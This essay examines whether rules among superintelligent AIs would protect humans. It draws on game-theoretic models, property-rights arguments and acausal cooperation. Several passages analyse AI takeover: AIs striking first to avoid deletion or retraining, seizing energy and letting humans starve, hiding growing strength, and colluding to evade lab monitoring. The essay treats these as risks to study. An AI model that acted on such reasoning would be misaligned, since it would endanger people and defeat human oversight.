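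Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves a lot open. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips? Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn its final goal. It could not do this by testing each version against a further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. Petersen suggests that it would look for coherence, choosing the version that fits best with its other aims and its beliefs about the world. The argument then runs as follows:

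1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, so it has to take their goals into account.
2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the AI's human designers, who had their own reasons for wanting paperclips.
4. The designers' goals are connected to other people's goals in the same way.
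5. An agent that tries to make everyone's goals cohere with its own is reasoning ethically, or something close to it.

For the first step, Petersen uses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense does not care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will care and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one rational person.

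The third step is the weakest. An agent protects its present goals because its successors will act on them, but it has no similar reason to serve the goals of its predecessors. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but many use contraception anyway. A superintelligence could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and not care. Coherence may not lead to kindness either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

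Petersen also accepts that the argument may fail for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip completely, down to its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing left to learn about its goal. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

If Petersen is right, superintelligences would become ethical because of how they learned their goals, not because they might destroy one another. A lone superintelligence with a vague goal would still have just as much to work out about what that goal meant. One with a simple goal would face the same danger from rivals, but it could protect itself with a treaty.

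In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes that designers build superintelligences to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". Such an AI would accept that it might be wrong, try out changes in small steps, and seek approval from humans and from AIs with different designs and goals before acting. A professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate can still admit that a student may be right on some point. A superintelligence could keep the same attitude by imagining an equally intelligent AI that disagreed with it. Without such restraint, each agent acts as if it alone could decide for the world, so even if 99 per cent of agents think a plan is harmful, the remaining 1 per cent may still carry it out.

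Part of this proposal bears on self-destruction. Schwitzgebel notes that two superintelligences may be unable to predict each other, because the only way to do so may be to run through all of the other's reasoning. Rivals with deadly weapons therefore have a selfish reason to move slowly and consult each other. But an AI has this reason to consult only those whose reactions are both dangerous and hard to predict. Human reactions might be neither, so an AI could consult nine rivals about a plan to dim the sun without asking any humans. It would then consult humans only if its designers had made it do so, as Schwitzgebel recommends.

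Humility might not be enough to protect humans even then. Schwitzgebel draws partly on Daoism, and imagines a superintelligence that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, letting nature take its sometimes painful course. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that this attitude could lead the superintelligence to preserve natural beauty against the wishes of the people who were part of it, or to manipulate them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment added that an AI which saw humans this way would have almost unlimited licence to experiment on or manage them.

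## Whether rules among AIs would cover humans

A superintelligence that cares nothing for humans could still keep rules that protect them. It might support a ban on something that threatens both AIs and humans, or protect humans because it needs their work. It might respect everyone's property because making an exception for humans would leave its own property less secure. Even if none of these reasons applied, another AI might value humans and bargain on their behalf. Hume and Gauthier thought that the rules of justice don't protect beings who can neither help nor harm the others, so humans' protection would depend largely on whether any of these conditions held, and for how long.

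### Dangers that both share

A ban protects bystanders when the danger would reach everyone. The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, for instance, protects newborn babies as well as the governments that signed it. But AIs do not breathe, eat or catch diseases, so some things that would kill every human would barely affect them. The table below is original analysis and assumes that the AIs run on computers on Earth and no longer need human workers.

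| Hazard | Harm to AIs | Harm to humans | Do AIs have their own reason to forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Severe, since it destroys power grids, data centres and chip factories | Severe, from blast, fallout and famine | Yes, unless their machines are well protected or off the planet |
| Engineered pandemic | None | Could kill nearly everyone | No |
| Loss of a breathable atmosphere | Slight, if enough gas remains to carry heat away | Fatal | No |
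| Runaway replicators | Severe, since they take over computers, energy or raw materials | Severe if they consume farmland or living things, milder if they are only software | Yes |
| Rogue successors | Severe, since a successor could destroy its makers | Probably severe | Yes, if the successor threatens AIs |

A data centre can run in pure nitrogen, with less rust and fewer fires. If A found a cheap industrial process that used up the world's oxygen, B would have no selfish reason to object. Even when a danger threatens both humans and AIs, the AIs would set the limit by what they themselves can withstand. They might agree to stop warming the planet only when their cooling systems began to fail, long after it had become too hot for humans to grow crops.

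A danger that AIs share can also make humans a target. The simplest way for AIs to prevent nuclear war may be to take nuclear weapons away from states, and the simplest way to prevent rogue successors may be to stop humans from building more AIs. Neither requires killing anyone, but an AI without impartial concern would kill humans rather than disarm them if that served its goals better.

Humans' prospects look better if AIs still need them. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, a pandemic that killed the staff would eventually stop the computers, so AIs would have a strong reason to prevent it. They would lose that reason once robots could do the same jobs.

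### Work for humans

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that humans could remain useful for longer than many people expect, perhaps long after AIs do every job better. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up least. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of billing. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

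Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers and is short of advanced chips. Any chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot is one it can't use to find primes. Humans can live without such chips, so the AI would gain by hiring people to look after its servers and giving them something it can easily spare in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. This trade could continue even if the AI became more intelligent, because the better it is at finding primes, the more of them it gives up when it diverts a chip to other work.

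The argument fails if the AI is short of something humans need to stay alive. Suppose a technician uses 50 kilowatt-hours a day, including food, heating and transport, and does a job that a robot could do with 10. An AI short of energy then loses 40 kilowatt-hours a day by keeping the technician instead of using the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Farming makes the comparison worse for humans, because crops store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels capture about 20 per cent.

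Comparative advantage implies that two parties can usually both gain by trading, but not that the weaker one will earn enough to live on. Trade therefore doesn't protect anyone whose upkeep costs more than the value of what they produce.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might overcome an energy shortage, for example by designing fusion reactors, and then lack only chips. This is possible, but the AI could also look for ways to do without people. Maintenance robots might run on older chips that are useless for finding primes, and a human competing with such a robot would have no comparative advantage.

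If humans stayed useful, rules among AIs might cover some of them. An AI whose servers depend on human technicians would want its rivals to agree not to harm those technicians, much as a farmer wants his neighbours to leave his horses alone. The agreement would not cover people who worked for nobody, or the technicians after they retired.

### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein mainly propose giving AIs the legal rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company would rather have an AI that shares 80 per cent of its goals than one that shares 40 per cent, so an AI with somewhat different goals can expect its owner to delete or retrain it. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. The payoffs are those of the weapons game multiplied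 by 1,000, with the AIs' payoff listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. Threatening AIs with punishment would not change this, because they already expect the worst.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the law makes humans treat obedient AIs somewhat better, so that humans get 3,500 by exploiting them and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs then get more by obeying than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such division would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave the humans with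 less than 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that gives humans nothing in return.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, though they could not enforce a contract not to go to war, since a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking at the start.

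| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is war, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a likelihood of about 6 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, because granting them before humans have to would be good evidence that humans want to trade.

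The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would just raise the number of deals required, but for a sufficiently impatient AI, no number would be enough. If an AI gives each deal 0.999 times the weight of the one before, all its future deals together are worth only 3,000 to it, which is too little. The multiplier has to be above 0.9994. With one deal a day, this means giving next year at least 80 per cent of the weight of this year, which a patient AI could easily do.

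A more serious problem is that the attacker's 5,000 never grows, which assumes that the winner does nothing with what it seized. Suppose an AI could use the captured resources to make everything it used to buy from humans. It would then gain 3 per round after the war, just as it would from trading, and attacking would stay 5,000 points ahead forever. In the long run, peace is better for the AI only if humans supply something it can't replace, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails once human labour has no value.

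Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AIs of "moderate" power, which could hurt humanity badly but would run a real risk in doing so. Some superintelligences might belong in this group. They think rights would make no difference with AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no losses. To keep AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets, and would fine them heavily for trying to gain power.

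The model also treats all AIs as one player. It can show when that player would stay at peace with humans, but not whether several AIs making rules for one another would make those rules cover humans too.

### Property rules that cover everyone

Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, gives a reason why rules among AIs might cover humans even if humans no longer do useful work. In the future he sketches, AIs earn wages and spend them on whatever they want, so a paperclip maximiser could take a job and buy paperclips. Humans live on their investments and on government welfare. The AIs could overpower the humans but don't rob them, just as working people don't rob pensioners, who are often defenceless too.

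One of Barnett's reasons is that AIs also age, in the sense that newer models make them obsolete. An AI that helped take property from a group too weak to resist would set a precedent, and it might one day belong to such a group itself.

A commenter, Marcel D, objected that this ignores the collective action problem. A single theft hardly weakens a norm, so each AI would do best to steal before the others did. Barnett replied that the objection confuses robbery with expropriation. The police can deal with a lone thief. Taking everything from a whole group requires many AIs to act together, and AIs that decide together can consider how their decision would affect them later. This is a good answer as long as no AI is strong enough to expropriate a whole group alone.

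The argument also depends on each generation of AIs expecting successors that do not share its goals. If AIs learned to build successors that did, they could age without fearing them, and humans might be the last generation with reason to fear its successors. But alignment might never be that good, and small errors could add up over many generations.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, develops the same idea in more detail. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks nationalised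 industry and requisitioned grain in 1918–21, output collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's does not depend on humans being useful. He thinks that even if humans did nothing but own property, AIs that robbed them would make their own property less secure. AIs might instead settle on property rights for a single dominant AI, for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or for AIs only. He considers all three unlikely if AIs develop gradually, in many varieties, inside an economy they share with humans. He points out that Amazon does not take the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

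In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with Assadi, the host Daniel Filan objected that AIs could protect only those who are useful. The Bolsheviks ruined the economy by taking from people who produced things, but if humans produced nothing, taking their property would not reduce production, and an AI that still had a job could feel safe.

Assadi answered with three kinds of AI: weak A, middling B and strong C. The A models may be useful now, but they too will someday be obsolete, with only their savings left, so they would not want a rule that lets the strong rob the useless. Upgrades might keep old AIs from becoming useless, but Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can inspect their workings directly.

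The more AIs could take from humans, the less the fear of being next would deter them. Suppose each AI owns 100 units and would gain 10 by dividing up everything humans own. Each AI does better to leave humans alone if the precedent gives it more than about a 9 per cent chance of losing everything later. If humans own so little that each AI would gain only 1 unit, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough. So the argument is strongest when humans own a small share of the world's wealth, but they would start out owning a large share.

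### Hens, mice and dodos

The AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that even a lasting society of AIs with laws and property would not protect humans. They also doubt that there will be several AIs in the long run, because one might get far ahead or the rivals might merge.

Human property law is elaborate, but it gives other animals no property. We protect some ecosystems and pets because of our own values and tastes, not because the animals have a claim on us. People did not recognize any property rights for the dodo, and until fairly recently they often did not respect those of humans from other cultures. Two AIs could likewise agree on what each of them owns and that neither will touch the other's things without a deal. They would not need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, because humans could do little to resist them.

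Barnett and Assadi expect an AI that robs humans to alarm other AIs, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he might rob you next. Similarly, an AI can be entirely reliable towards other AIs and still take whatever it likes from humans, and the other AIs may know this.

They may know it because AIs can perhaps inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Two AIs could also supervise the building of a third that both trust. Humans could not safely join such a project, because they could not design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell which of the AIs' proposed designs would cheat them.

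Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. The law requires the people to obey the mice and to use most of the city's property for the mice's benefit. Anyone can predict that the people would soon hold nearly all the power, because the law gives control to those least able to keep it, though nobody can say exactly when the arrangement would end or what would replace it.

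Barnett had already answered the comparison with animals in the comments on his post, pointing out that we share no legal system or culture with animals and cannot make contracts with them. If weakness alone explained how we treat animals, he argued, we would also rob pensioners and small countries. Assadi adds, citing the researcher Katja Grace, that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes, if we could talk to them. Humans don't have that problem with AIs, because AIs can talk to us.

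This explains why trade with animals never began, but not why trade that had begun would continue after one side had nothing left to offer. Pensioners are also a special case, because nearly everyone who might rob them has parents and expects to grow old, whereas no AI will ever become a human. An AI might become obsolete, but that would give it a reason to protect humans only if it saw obsolete AIs and humans as the same kind of thing.

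In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett suggests comparing AIs instead to people genetically engineered to be much smarter than the rest of us. He would expect such people to work mostly within existing institutions, not to overthrow the government. But they would still need air and food, and most would love ordinary relatives, so they would have motives that an indifferent superintelligence lacks.

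Assadi's doubts about mind-reading are more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a jointly built AI might contain a hidden back door. If AIs have to judge one another mostly by past behaviour, then how an AI has treated humans is part of its record. The other AIs would still have to decide whether mistreating humans made an AI more likely to mistreat them. They might see it as a sign of general untrustworthiness, like cheating at cards, or as something closer to eating eggs, which may have no bearing on how a person treats the neighbours.

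### While humans own the hardware

Mice did not build the city they live in, and nobody there needs them. Humans would start in a much stronger position than the mice because they would have all the computers and power stations, and the authority to write the first laws.

Humans may not gain much protection by writing the laws. In the city of mice, the laws favour the mice from the first day, and Yudkowsky and Soares still expect the mice to lose. Being able to enforce the laws matters more. If the mice could cut off the city's only water supply, the people might obey them for some time, but they would also start digging wells. Humans who control the electricity are in a similar position until AIs have their own power stations.

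Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to make this last. One is for humans to set up a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. The AIs would lose far more than the humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on older kinds of chip. Even a fair chance of such a loss would make war less attractive to the AIs.

Ownership also weakens the comparison with the hen. The hen never had legal title to her eggs, and the farmer's title to his barn does not depend on hers. AIs, however, would get their first property from humans. If A buys a data centre from a human company, its claim against B depends on the company having owned it, so a rule that human ownership never counted would put A's purchase in doubt.

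AIs could get around this by choosing a cut-off date. They would keep everything they owned on that date, and human titles would lapse. The rule is simple and leaves every AI richer. Weaker AIs might resist it for fear that a second cut-off would cancel their own titles, so it matters a good deal whether they would be powerful enough to stop it.

The danger would probably be greatest before the end. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all hardware and double their holdings every year, while humans keep what they have.

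| Year | AIs' share of hardware | Chance of being robbed next that would deter the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 7 | 56% | 44% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

At the start, almost nothing except their own weakness would deter the AIs from seizing human property. After fourteen years they could probably take all of it, but they would gain so little that a slight fear of setting a precedent would be enough to stop them. The property is least safe in the years between, when AIs may be strong enough to seize it and it is still worth seizing. The figures assume that all hardware is alike. If humans held something that AIs badly wanted and could not make, such as the best sites for cooling, the AIs would be tempted for longer.

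This gives humans a reason to slow the AIs' growth until they have more reliable protection. It also gives a fast-growing AI a reason to hide how strong it is. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that legal freedoms would reduce the incentive to deceive, because an AI could pursue its goals openly. But an AI that planned to use its strength later would still have a reason to hide it.

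### AIs that care about humans

Humans may not have to protect themselves if some AIs do it for them. Companies are trying to build AIs that serve people, and if even a few succeed, a society of superintelligences would include some that value humans. Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) proposes encouraging leading AIs to adopt principles that respect the well-being of "diverse intelligences". Yamakawa hopes these AIs will act as an immune system for a society of humans and AIs. According to a commenter who defended the manifesto, Yamakawa accepts that humans would have limited value to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. AIs that protected humans would therefore have to care about human well-being for its own sake.

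Such patrons could insist on some protection if they were strong enough to make a war destructive or its outcome uncertain. As in the bargaining model of war, they can refuse any peace that gives them less than they expect from fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and leaves the rest to the winner. If the patrons' chance of winning is *p*, they can expect 80*p* per cent of all resources from fighting, so they can insist on at least that much in a peace.

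It is uncertain how much power patrons need for a given chance of winning. The odds might match each side's share of power. But a larger force can concentrate several attackers on each defender, so the odds might instead match the squares of those shares. In that case, patrons with a tenth of all power would face odds of 81 to 1.

| Share of resources that humans need | Chance of winning that patrons need | Share of power, if odds match power | Share of power, if odds follow the squares |
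|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 44% |

These figures only illustrate the method, and they assume that the patrons spend their whole share on humans. They suggest that while the AIs are all on Earth, the patrons would have to be a major power, because humans may need a tenth or more of the resources within reach. Once AIs can use the rest of the solar system, humans would need only a tiny fraction of what is within reach, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. A small group of patrons might then be enough, if humans had survived that long.

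It also helps if the patrons' wishes are modest. Suppose the AIs merge and give the patrons' goal a weight of 0.05 and everyone else's a weight of 0.95. If leaving the Earth to humans raises the patrons' score by 80 points and lowers the others' by 0.1, the weighted gain is 4 points and the weighted loss is about 0.1, so the merged AI leaves the Earth alone. If the patrons wanted as many humans as possible, they would compete with the others for every ton of matter, and with so low a weight they would probably get nothing.

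Caring about humans also weakens the patrons in bargaining. A rival could threaten to release a pandemic unless the patrons gave up some of their hardware. The patrons could not credibly answer by threatening a war that would kill the humans too. Their threat to fight is believable only if the humans would die anyway, because then the patrons would have no humans left to protect. Patrons that also have other goals might not fight even then.

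Not every AI that protected some humans would protect all of them. One that served a company's shareholders would bargain for their interests. Another might value humans but want them to live in a way that few people would choose, such as in a small population that never complained.

Humans would also have to know which AIs were really on their side, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could tell. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested a partial solution in a comment on Barnett's post. If a lab uses several different AIs and at least one refuses to collude, it can report a harmful plan and explain what is wrong with it. People can often follow an explanation they could not have worked out themselves. Greenblatt warned that the AIs might all collude anyway, since they could be very similar and have similar values.

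Animals already have patrons of this kind, because many people care about them and have won laws against cruelty, but the result is not very encouraging. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming is still legal and common, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent animal suffering. Dogs and cats have done much better, but another commenter on Barnett's post observed that they did so by becoming strongly adapted to what humans want.

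## Norms among superintelligences elsewhere in the cosmos

An AI that had taken over the Earth would have no rivals here to make rules with, but more powerful minds might exist elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that far more advanced beings probably do exist, that they may share norms, and that any superintelligence we build would have reason to follow those norms.

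### The cosmic host

By a "cosmic host", Bostrom means whatever being or group of beings has the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, counting any other universes. He thinks there probably is one, because it could exist in several different ways:

- Space may be infinite, in which case it probably contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.
- Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes.
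- We may be living in a simulation, which would mean that somebody is running it.
- A god may exist.
- Humans may one day build superintelligences that join the host.

None of this requires aliens nearby. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that the part of the universe we can observe contains any.

Most members of such a host could never reach the Earth. A simulator could, but it might have a reason not to interfere. Bostrom compares such a simulator to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it.

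Beings that never reach the Earth could still influence what happens here. Suppose an AI, A, rules the Earth and wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere in the universe. A civilisation in a distant galaxy, C, cares about weak beings everywhere and can work out roughly how an AI like A would behave. C makes some paperclips if it expects such AIs to spare the weak, and none otherwise. If A can work out C's policy, it has a reason to spare humans, even though A and C never communicate.

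This works only if A values paperclips it will never see. An AI that counts only its own paperclips, as Salib would expect, would gain nothing from C's. A simulator could still influence such an AI by rewarding it directly, and so could a civilisation it expected to meet as it spread through space.

Bostrom describes two ways that members of the host could come to share norms. Their values might converge, perhaps because societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves all end up with similar values. Even misaligned AIs might mostly go wrong in the same direction, though nobody understands the process well enough to know. If the members' values stay different, they might still coordinate by dealing with one another directly or, when they can't meet, by predicting one another's choices. Even members at war might support a common norm, just as two warring countries can both wish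 for an arbiter strong enough to stop them.

We have a prudential reason to respect such norms, because the host may treat us better or worse depending on what we do. Bostrom also gives three moral reasons. The norms might be part of morality itself. Even if not, we may owe others some deference, just as a traveller strong enough to shut the window of a sleeping compartment may still owe it to the other passengers to leave it open. And beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about right and wrong too.

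A selfish AI would care only about the prudential reason. Bostrom accepts that moral reasons would move a superintelligence only if it already had moral motives. He also suggests that the host might judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself, and that game theory may be "morally suspect". An AI that obeyed only out of calculation might therefore not satisfy the host.

### Cooperating without contact

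Coordination between agents that never interact is called "acausal" because neither agent physically affects the other. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose A and B run the same program in two sealed rooms and play the weapons game once. Since their programs and situations are identical, they will make the same choice. They can get 3 each or 1 each, but never 5 and 0, so A seems to do better by cooperating.

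If B is only similar to A, the answer depends on how similar. Let *r* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then gives A an average of 3*r*, and defecting gives it *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better if *r* is above about 0.71.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that A still does better by defecting, because A's choice does not cause B's. FairBot avoids the dispute because it can read its opponent's program before choosing. An AI dealing with another AI in a distant galaxy cannot read its program, so it must reason about what minds like its own would do.

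In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) extended the idea to civilisations throughout a large universe or multiverse. He argued that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to do the same for ours. The partners need not be able to help each other directly. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) describes three very similar agents in a circle, where each can give money only to the next. None can repay its benefactor, but if each reasons that the others will choose as it does, they all give, so each receives money.

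They also offer a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can spend $1 on its own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice makes each like-minded agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. The expected spending on your values is as follows.

| Source | If you keep $1 | If you share $3 |
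|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

Sharing is the better choice here because almost all the benefit comes from strangers. With these numbers, sharing stops being worthwhile if your link to strangers is less than about a third as strong as your link to like-minded agents. Nguyen and Aldred say the real ratio is highly contested, and they take no joint position on it.

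DiGiovanni raised another objection in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*. If an agent makes real sacrifices to cooperate and gets nothing back, selection will work against agents like it. Among rivals on Earth, an AI that gave resources to distant strangers would grow more slowly than one that kept them. The objection is weaker for an AI that already rules the planet, because it has no faster-growing rival to replace it.

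### Respect for boundaries

Critch, who had earlier studied mergers between AIs, proposed in 2023 that civilisations which never meet are more likely to agree on general norms than to strike individual bargains. Critch calls this "acausal normalcy". Reasoning about which norms everyone could accept takes far less computing than bargaining by simulating one another, and it avoids the endless loop of simulations, much as FairBot's proof does. Following a widely shared norm also pleases more civilisations than making paperclips, which pleases only those that want them. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long reasoned about norms in a similar way.

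The leading candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Ask before you enter my home" is a rule of this kind, unlike "copy this season's fashions". Beings with nothing else in common might recognise the first rule, because anything alive has an inside to protect. The norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

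A norm of respecting boundaries would be very good for humans if it covered them. An AI would have to stay out of people's bodies and homes, which is much less demanding than sharing their values, and people would not have to be strong or useful to benefit. But hens have skin and bacteria have membranes, and most people respect neither. The norm therefore needs a further rule about whose boundaries count, and superintelligences could agree to respect only one another's.

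Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their goals. He added that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, as he fears ours will, most members of this cosmic society may be unaligned AIs. Critch replied that even a merger depends on boundaries, because the parties have to decide how much to combine and guard against a partner that exaggerates its preferences to get a better deal. This gives merging AIs a reason to respect one another's boundaries, but not those of anyone outside the merger. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

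### An AI unsure of its rank

A superintelligence might be unsure whether something else was as far above it as it was above humans, even though it would not be behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) bases an argument on this doubt. An advanced civilisation could simulate a world in which one agent believes it has won absolute power, and watch how that agent treats the weak. If it treats them well, the simulators give it more resources outside the simulation. They could also edit its reasoning so that it never noticed anything odd. An AI that had conquered the Earth therefore could not rule out that it was taking such a test.

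The chance that an AI is being tested might be tiny, but sparing humans would take very little of what it controls. Suppose that sparing them takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and that passing the test would double those resources. The AI should then spare humans if the chance of a test is above one in a billion. The essay estimates that the AI might eventually control about 10²² stars, so a billionth would still be ten trillion stars.

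Probabilities this small can support almost any conclusion. A simulator might just as well reward the AI for wasting no resources on humans. One commenter saw no reason why a civilisation that had never faced a problem like ours with AI would run such tests. Matolcsi, who defended a related idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, asked how the AI would know whom to be kind to, since the simulators might be crystal people who care only that nobody breaks rocks. The essay's author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for them all. Matolcsi replied that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but perhaps not for everything a simulator might count as an agent.

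He would start with bargains between worlds much like ours. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history constantly branches, so humans may keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. Humans who kept control could give resources to the goals of AIs that spare humans in other branches. An AI could work out what these humans wanted far more easily than what crystal people wanted.

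Soares, whose essay Matolcsi was answering, doubted that decision theory would save us. An AI that wants paperclips keeps a bargain only if it gets more paperclips that way, so what the other side gives must depend on whether the AI keeps its word. Soares compares a partner who gives its share regardless to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the AI gains nothing by cooperating with either. Humans in another branch would therefore have to predict accurately what a superintelligence would do, perhaps with the help of an equally capable AI of their own.

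### Whether the host would favour humans

The members of a host might weigh one another's interests in many ways. Bostrom imagines one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, or more votes for the powerful. Humans would do fairly well if each civilisation had one vote but would hardly count if votes were allotted by energy. Norms weighted by power would leave out the weak, much as rules made for mutual advantage do.

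Bostrom advises building superintelligences that are modest, lawful and cooperative towards the host, rather than picking the scheme we consider fairest and insisting on it. He warns that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise", and compares it to the selfishness of a person who pursues only his own interests. In the extreme case, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Such an AI might also give up humans if it concluded that the host preferred that.

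The host might like AIs with human values. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so an AI with their values would be content with a modest share and easier to live with than one that wanted every galaxy. But Bostrom notes that if failures of alignment usually produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs that resulted from such failures, it might prefer our attempts at alignment to fail too.

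An AI's interest in the host's norms might also fade as it gained power and knowledge. Bostrom observes that some prudential reasons depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that may not last. An AI that had explored its surroundings and met nobody stronger would have less to fear. But it might never lose its doubts entirely, because a good enough simulation would look the same from inside as a real universe.

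### The weakest link

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Advanced beings are rational in roughly our sense | Minds that evolved in other surroundings may reason very differently |
| Some of them can coordinate on a cosmic scale | Messages take millennia, and acausal coordination needs similar minds |
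| They have stable preferences about distant places | They may be indifferent, in hiding or dormant |
| Those preferences give us reasons to act | The host may be only a small part of all advanced civilisations |
| A superintelligence could discover them | Pure reasoning may not show whether a host exists |

If each of the five assumptions had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 per cent.

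The last assumption looks weakest, because every version of the argument needs it. Coordination between galaxies is doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it if the host is a lone simulator. The AI has to work out what the host wants whether the host is one simulator or a million civilisations, and it will probably never hear from the host. Nguyen and Aldred think we can make some broad guesses, such as that agents who reason this way tend to want more resources. That guess does nothing to protect humans, because Earth is full of resources such agents would want.

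*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) illustrates on a small scale how far such guesses can differ. Its author gave language models 30 invented dilemmas and asked them to choose between human welfare, less suffering and the supposed preferences of a cosmic host. Some runs included a document that assumed such a host was 90 per cent likely to exist. With the document, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 7 to 10 per cent, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell slightly.

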